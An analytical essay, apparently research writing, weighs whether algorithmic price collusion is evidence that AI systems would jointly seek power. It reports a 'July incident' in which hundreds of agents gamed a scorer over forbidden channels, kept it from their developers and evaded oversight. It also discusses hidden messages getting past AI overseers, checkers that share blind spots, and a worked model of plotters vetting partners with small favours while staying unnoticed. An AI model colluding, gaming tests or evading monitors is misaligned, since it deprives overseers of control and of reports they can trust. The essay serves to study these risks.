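Here $m$ is the share of agents choosing A minus the share choosing B, $\tanh$ is a function that rises smoothly from −1 to 1, and $\beta$ measures how strongly the majority attracts an agent. Suppose 60 per cent have chosen A, so $m$ is 0.2. If $\beta$ is 2, the next agent chooses A with probability 0.69. This is above 0.6, so A's lead tends to grow until about 98 per cent have chosen A. If $\beta$ is 0.5, the probability is only 0.55, so the lead tends to shrink.

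The largest group that could reach agreement was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B and 80 for GPT-4o. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached agreement with 1,000 agents, the largest group tested. These models are all old now, and more capable ones generally managed larger groups.

Conformity may have contributed to the attack on Hugging Face, where at least one agent gave its peers' participation as a reason to continue. It could either hinder or help a joint bid against developers, because systems that copy the majority would stay out until most others had joined, and then join too. De Marzo thinks the result shows only that a basic ingredient of cooperation is present. His agents had no goal, no work to divide and nothing to lose.

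### Compared with pricing and a joint bid

The table sets the July incident and the AE Studio trials beside the pricing experiments and a joint bid for power.

| Feature | Pricing experiments | July incident | AE Studio trials | Joint bid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makers | Often one, sometimes several | One | Six | One or several |
| Aim | Each seller's own profit | A passing score for everyone | Help for one side, a secret for the other | Power, perhaps for different ends |
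| Communication | Usually only through prices | Free, on a forbidden channel | Free, on a forum | Probably needed, and hidden |
| Repetition | Hundreds of rounds to millions | Constant contact for days | One task | Once, or a few times |
| Human response | Usually none | Hugging Face cut off access after two days, and OpenAI later deactivated the main model | None during the task | Active resistance |
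| Stakes for the AI systems | Some profit | A score many thought they had already lost | One task, sometimes replacement | Retraining or shutdown |
| Against the developer's or user's wishes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The newer evidence adds most in the last row. If AI systems never acted together against the people in charge of them, pricing collusion would still be unsurprising, but the July incident would be very surprising. In that incident, hundreds of agents acknowledged or ignored the limits of their task and carried on together, and none of them told anyone.

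This case is much less informative about an alliance of systems with different goals. The same method of fooling the scorer would have helped every agent with an impossible task, so the agents had no gains to divide and little reason to betray one another. The GPT-5.6 Sol agents ran on a different model, but it came from the same company and they had the same kind of task. Language models from different companies have kept prices high together, but each had the same instruction to maximise profit.

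The agents also did not have to make the hardest decision in a joint attempt, which is whether to commit before knowing who else will. An agent that arrived on 11 July could see hundreds of others already at work. Its contribution might be useful even if nobody else joined, and it seldom considered that people might punish it, so doubts about the other participants hardly mattered.

The incident weakens Drexler's claim that developers can easily limit the channels between systems. OpenAI intended these agents to have no channels between them, but the agents opened several. The agents never had the different histories and opposed goals that Drexler also recommends, so the incident doesn't show how well those would have worked.

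## What the pricing results still say about the risk

Pricing collusion should make someone who is unsure about AI coalitions against humans slightly more worried. A short calculation shows roughly how much, and why other observations could be stronger evidence.

### How far the estimate moves

Suppose that, before hearing about any pricing research, a person gives a 10 per cent chance to the hypothesis that AI systems from different makers would join a bid for power if they could. Suppose also that pricing collusion has a probability of 0.95 if the hypothesis is true and 0.85 if it is false. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured the probabilities.

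The hypothesis is true in 100 of 1,000 imagined worlds. Pricing collusion appears in 95 of those 100 and in 765 of the other 900. A person who observes pricing collusion is therefore in one of 860 worlds, and the hypothesis is true in 95 of them, or 11 per cent.

The same calculation works with odds. The likelihood ratio is the probability of an observation if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Multiplying the old odds by this ratio gives the new odds:

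$$\frac{0.95}{0.85}\times\frac{0.10}{0.90}\approx 1.12\times 0.111\approx 0.124$$

Odds of 0.124 to 1 are again a probability of 11 per cent.

Now suppose that, in a well-designed test, AI systems from rival companies hid one another's sabotage from the people who had told them to report it. If this has a probability of 0.6 when the hypothesis is true and 0.2 when it is false, the likelihood ratio is 3 and the estimate rises from 10 to 25 per cent. If AI systems would join a bid for power, this result is less likely than pricing collusion. It still raises the estimate much more, because it is far less likely than pricing collusion if they wouldn't.

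The 0.85 is high because even table-based programs collude, and they have no concept of people or power. Hammond and colleagues note that it may be hard to say such basic systems intend to collude. One could argue that both figures should be 0.95, which would leave the estimate at 10 per cent. But a small gap between them seems reasonable, because if advanced systems cooperate easily, learning systems in general probably do too.

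Even if pricing collusion were certain when the hypothesis is true, the ratio would be only 1/0.85, or about 1.18. For the ratio to reach 3, the probability of pricing collusion could be no higher than a third in worlds where AI systems would refuse to join a bid for power.

Pricing collusion might be stronger evidence about AI coalitions against humans if it came from a general tendency to side with other AI systems. Researchers could test this by checking whether the models that collude most on prices are also the ones that cover for other systems in unrelated tasks. The existing evidence suggests that collusion doesn't come from such a tendency, since Fish and colleagues greatly changed how much a model colluded by rewording part of its prompt.

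Pricing studies after the first few add little evidence, because most of them show the same thing, that learning systems can keep prices high when they interact repeatedly. Once a few studies have shown this, another such result is nearly certain whether or not the hypothesis is true. Ten such studies therefore have a combined likelihood ratio below 3, which is roughly what ten independent observations with a ratio of 1.12 each would give.

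A failure to collude on prices would usually be weak evidence too. Lee's market with models from four makers hardly colluded, but an erratic seller may have caused that. If such a failure has a probability of 0.45 when the hypothesis is true and 0.50 when it is false, the estimate falls only from 10 to 9 per cent. It would be more surprising if no pricing algorithm had ever colluded. Under the original numbers, that outcome has a probability of 0.05 if the hypothesis is true and 0.15 if it is false, which would cut the estimate from 10 to under 4 per cent. This figure is fragile, because raising the probability of collusion if the hypothesis is false from 0.85 to 0.90 would change it to 5 per cent.

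### Harm without an agreement

Pricing research is more useful as a warning about what to look for than as evidence about AI coalitions against humans. It shows that systems can coordinate at a third party's expense without exchanging messages, intending harm or agreeing on anything, so someone who looks only for a plot will miss this kind of coordination.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against price-fixing, applies only where there is an agreement, and courts have not treated tacit collusion as one. In *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox*, Sethi gives two reasons. First, tacit collusion is hard to prove, because firms that raise prices together may be reacting separately to the same change in costs. Second, it is hard to remedy, because a judge who banned it would have to set prices or stop firms from publishing them.

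In one case that Sethi describes, drivers on Martha's Vineyard paid an average of 56 cents a gallon more than those on nearby Cape Cod. The plaintiffs accused four of the island's nine petrol stations of fixing prices. The court had no evidence of an express agreement, and explained that stations that can easily read one another's signs can reach high prices without one.

Software can have this effect even when only one firm uses it. The US Federal Trade Commission alleges that an Amazon program called Project Nessie predicted whether rival shops would follow a price increase. Amazon raised the price where they seemed likely to, and the program reversed the increase if they didn't. According to the complaint, this earned Amazon more than $1 billion in net profit from 2016 to 2018. The rivals had no contact with Amazon and may not have known the program existed. The court treated it as the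 conduct of a single firm, so the part of the law that deals with agreements doesn't apply.

Two simple pricing rules once pushed the price of a biology textbook on Amazon above $23 million. One seller set its price at 1.27059 times its rival's, and the rival set its own at 0.99830 times the first seller's. Each time both had updated, the price rose by about 27 per cent, so a starting price of $100 would pass $23 million after 52 rounds. Each rule looks harmless on its own, so inspecting the programs one at a time would not have revealed the problem.

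Under British law, the CMA can open a market investigation and remedy the effects of coordination without having to prove that the firms reached any understanding, tacit or explicit.

Sethi argues that American courts could act too, because they can test an algorithm in ways they cannot test a manager. Experts could read its code for rules that tie its price to a rival's. They could run a learning algorithm in a simulated market to see whether it settles on rewards and punishments. Where firms share a supplier, they could check whether prices rise as more firms sign up.

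The simulation test may be harder than it sounds, given the dispute over whether Calvano and colleagues' programs punish price cuts. Any algorithm that keeps prices high without threats would also pass the test. The shared-supplier test is more promising because it directly measures the effect on buyers.

AI developers could use a similar approach on systems that check one another's work, by planting known errors and counting how many each checker lets through. If a checker misses 5 per cent of most systems' errors but 20 per cent of one particular system's, the developers have a problem, whatever its cause. Reading the systems' messages is still worthwhile. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment in which GPT-4, now an old model, got a hidden message past an AI overseer 26 per cent of the time. But if checkers had simply fallen into a habit of leniency, there would be no hidden message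 to find.

### When rivals share a supplier

Competitors can also act alike because they all rely on the same outside company, as landlords did with RealPage. Lawyers call one version of this a hub-and-spoke conspiracy, in which the supplier is the hub and the competing firms are the spokes. Plaintiffs must also show a "rim", which Foley's *Third Circuit Revives Algorithmic Price-Fixing Claims Against Atlantic City Hotel-Casinos* (2026) describes as an agreement among the competitors to let the hub set their prices.

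American appeals courts have reached different results in two cases about Cendyn, whose software recommends hotel room prices. In 2025 the Ninth Circuit rejected a claim against casino hotels that used the software. On 29 July 2026 the Third Circuit revived a similar claim by guests of casino hotels in Atlantic City, as Covington's *Third Circuit Reinstates Algorithmic Pricing Antitrust Lawsuit* (2026) reports.

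Unlike the plaintiffs in the earlier case, the Atlantic City guests alleged that the hotels exchanged confidential prices through the software, according to Morgan Lewis' *Cornish-Adebiyi* (2026). Courts have generally taken claims more seriously when rivals pool confidential data than when the software uses public data or a firm's own, according to *The Antitrust Landscape for Algorithmic Pricing* from the news site PYMNTS. The newer ruling only lets the case continue. As PYMNTS notes, the court did not determine how the software works or whether anyone broke the law.

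AI systems that run on the same model may act alike without exchanging any data. Hammond and colleagues point out that two systems' decisions can become correlated through a common cause as well as through communication. Shared training is such a cause, and a rule that stopped the systems from communicating would not remove it.

The usual safeguard of consulting several systems then becomes much weaker. Suppose three checkers each miss 10 per cent of errors. If their misses are independent, all three miss the same error only once in 1,000 cases. But if half of each checker's misses come from a blind spot that all three share, the three together miss about 5 per cent of errors, 50 times as many. Gradient Institute's *Scaling sameness* warns that such failures are hard to notice, because systems that make the same mistake look like systems that have independently confirmed the answer.

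Models can share blind spots without forming a coalition, and a developer can reduce these by using differently trained models. Lee's results suggest that using models from different makers may not be enough, since firms using Gemini and Claude settled on high prices together. A common supplier also creates a danger that doesn't depend on AI intentions, because anyone who gained control of a widely used model could simultaneously influence all the companies that rely on it.

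### Losing influence step by step

Pricing collusion is a better model for a gradual loss of control, in which people lose influence a little at a time without any group of AI systems seizing power. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies this risk as unintentional and caused by many systems rather than a single agent, with no single defining event.

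Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose power without AI systems coordinating to seek it. In their account, economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on people. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70 per cent of the economy and workers' pay is about 60 per cent. If AI systems did most of the work, most income would no longer go to workers, and companies would have less reason to make what people want. A government funded by taxes on AI companies would depend less on its citizens.

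Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, described an early version of this worry in *What failure looks like* (2019). Machine learning is best at goals that are easy to measure, and these are often slightly different from what people want. For example, a police force can reduce reported crime by preventing crimes or by discouraging people from reporting them. Trial and error can lead to either method, and the second may be easier. People can correct the measure for a while, but the system may eventually become too complicated for them to understand. Christiano thinks there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong.

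Most of the differences between pricing and a joint bid matter less here. The systems interact constantly, so habits have time to form. Each step is low-risk, so no system has to risk its existence on what the others will do. They don't need to plan, keep secrets or recognise willing partners. Their owners usually profit, as petrol station owners do.

The likelihood ratio should therefore be somewhat higher for the hypothesis that AI systems will fall into habits that seriously erode people's influence. If the probability of pricing collusion is 0.95 when this hypothesis is true and 0.6 when it is false, the ratio is about 1.6, which raises an estimate of 10 per cent to 15. The 0.6 is lower than the earlier figure because repeated dealings between narrow optimisers could cause both problems, and that cause is more likely to be weak if such habits never become serious. The probability still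 isn't very low, because people could have a problem with prices and keep control of everything else.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios include feedback that worsens the danger but omit feedback that would slow it, such as political opposition. People in these scenarios are about as passive as the buyers in a pricing simulation. He argues that in real life, the expectation of powerful AI could by itself provoke a major conflict, much as a rumour can cause a bank run.

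Jedlička is right that a forecast is incomplete if it leaves out human resistance. Kulveit and colleagues partly answer this objection by arguing that companies that gain from automation can spend their profits on influencing politics and public opinion, which weakens the institutions people would use to resist. Christiano also expects that states that slow down would fall behind economically and militarily. Neither argument shows that resistance must fail.

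### When competition does the damage

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), AI researcher Andrew Critch illustrates the limit of the pricing analogy with a story about companies that adopt software to manage staff and make deals. Companies that keep people in charge are slower and lose business. The automated companies trade more and more with one another, until they can run without outside input. They still sell people plenty of cheap goods, but they mostly produce for other automated companies. Eventually they use up resources that people need to survive.

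Competition causes the problem in this story, and the companies do not collude. Prices are low, so a regulator looking for overcharging would find none. Critch points out that a legal case would be hard to bring, because American competition policy judges harm mainly by its effect on consumers. More competition between sellers is the standard remedy for pricing collusion, but here it would make the problem worse.

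A small example shows the reversal. Suppose that two companies each earn 10 a year while both keep people in charge of important decisions. One that drops this oversight earns 12 while its rival keeps it. If both drop it, they cut prices to compete and each earns 8. In the earlier condition for collusion, $D$ is now 12, $C$ is 10 and $N$ is 8, so both can keep their oversight if the discount factor is at least

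$$\frac{12-10}{12-8}=0.5$$

The mechanism that makes drivers overpay for petrol could also help companies keep human oversight. It would probably be less reliable here, because a company can see its rival's prices but can't easily see how carefully the rival's managers check decisions.

If each company's software in Critch's story served its shareholders, they could tell it to spend the profits on things they valued, including clean water and farmland. The story therefore works only if the software's goals drift away from the shareholders' or the shareholders lose the ability to give it instructions. Critch includes both, but competition alone explains neither. Pricing experiments can't explain them either, because the software's goals are fixed in those experiments.

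### A bid made of small steps

AI systems could spread a joint bid for power over thousands of small acts, such as approving a slightly excessive permission or overlooking another system's error. The systems would then interact repeatedly, and each act would carry little risk, so the bid would differ much less from price collusion.

Small steps would help the plotters find reliable partners. In the earlier example, a bid that needed ten systems was worth joining only if each partner was about 98 per cent likely to take part. Suppose a system starts with even odds that a potential partner is willing, then does it small favours and watches whether it returns them. A willing partner returns a favour 90 per cent of the time, and an unwilling one does so by accident 30 per cent of the time. Each returned favour triples the odds that the partner is willing, so after four in a row they are 81 to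 1, a probability of nearly 99 per cent.

This method cannot expose a decoy, because a developer posing as a willing system would return the favours too. The favours also leave traces. Ten systems form 45 pairs, so four favours per pair make 180. If developers have a 1 per cent chance of noticing each favour, the chance that they notice none is only 16 per cent. If they have a 0.1 per cent chance, it is 84 per cent. The risk to the plotters therefore depends heavily on how closely developers look and how they respond to what they find. If developers treat every case as an ordinary mistake, the plotters can continue. If one discovery leads developers to examine all the systems involved, being caught in a small step can harm the plotters as much as being caught in a large one.

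Splitting a bid for control into small steps also doesn't remove the need for a decisive one, unless people never try to take back control. In the second part of Christiano's account, some systems seek influence for its own sake. At first they gain it by being useful, because they would lose their position if they misbehaved early. They stop cooperating with people once people could no longer recover from many systems failing at the same time, perhaps during a war or a serious cyberattack. Until then, the systems deal with each other repeatedly for months or years, as sellers do. But each system still has to judge whether enough others will act at the decisive moment, and pricing collusion provides very little evidence about that choice.

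He also describes a version without open conflict, in which military leaders give an order and nothing happens. It might look bloodless, but only because humans would no longer command the forces that could have carried out the order. The systems might have reached that position through a plan or through habits that nobody intended. Either way, the practical precaution is for developers and governments to test regularly whether important systems stop when ordered to, while a failure can still be corrected.
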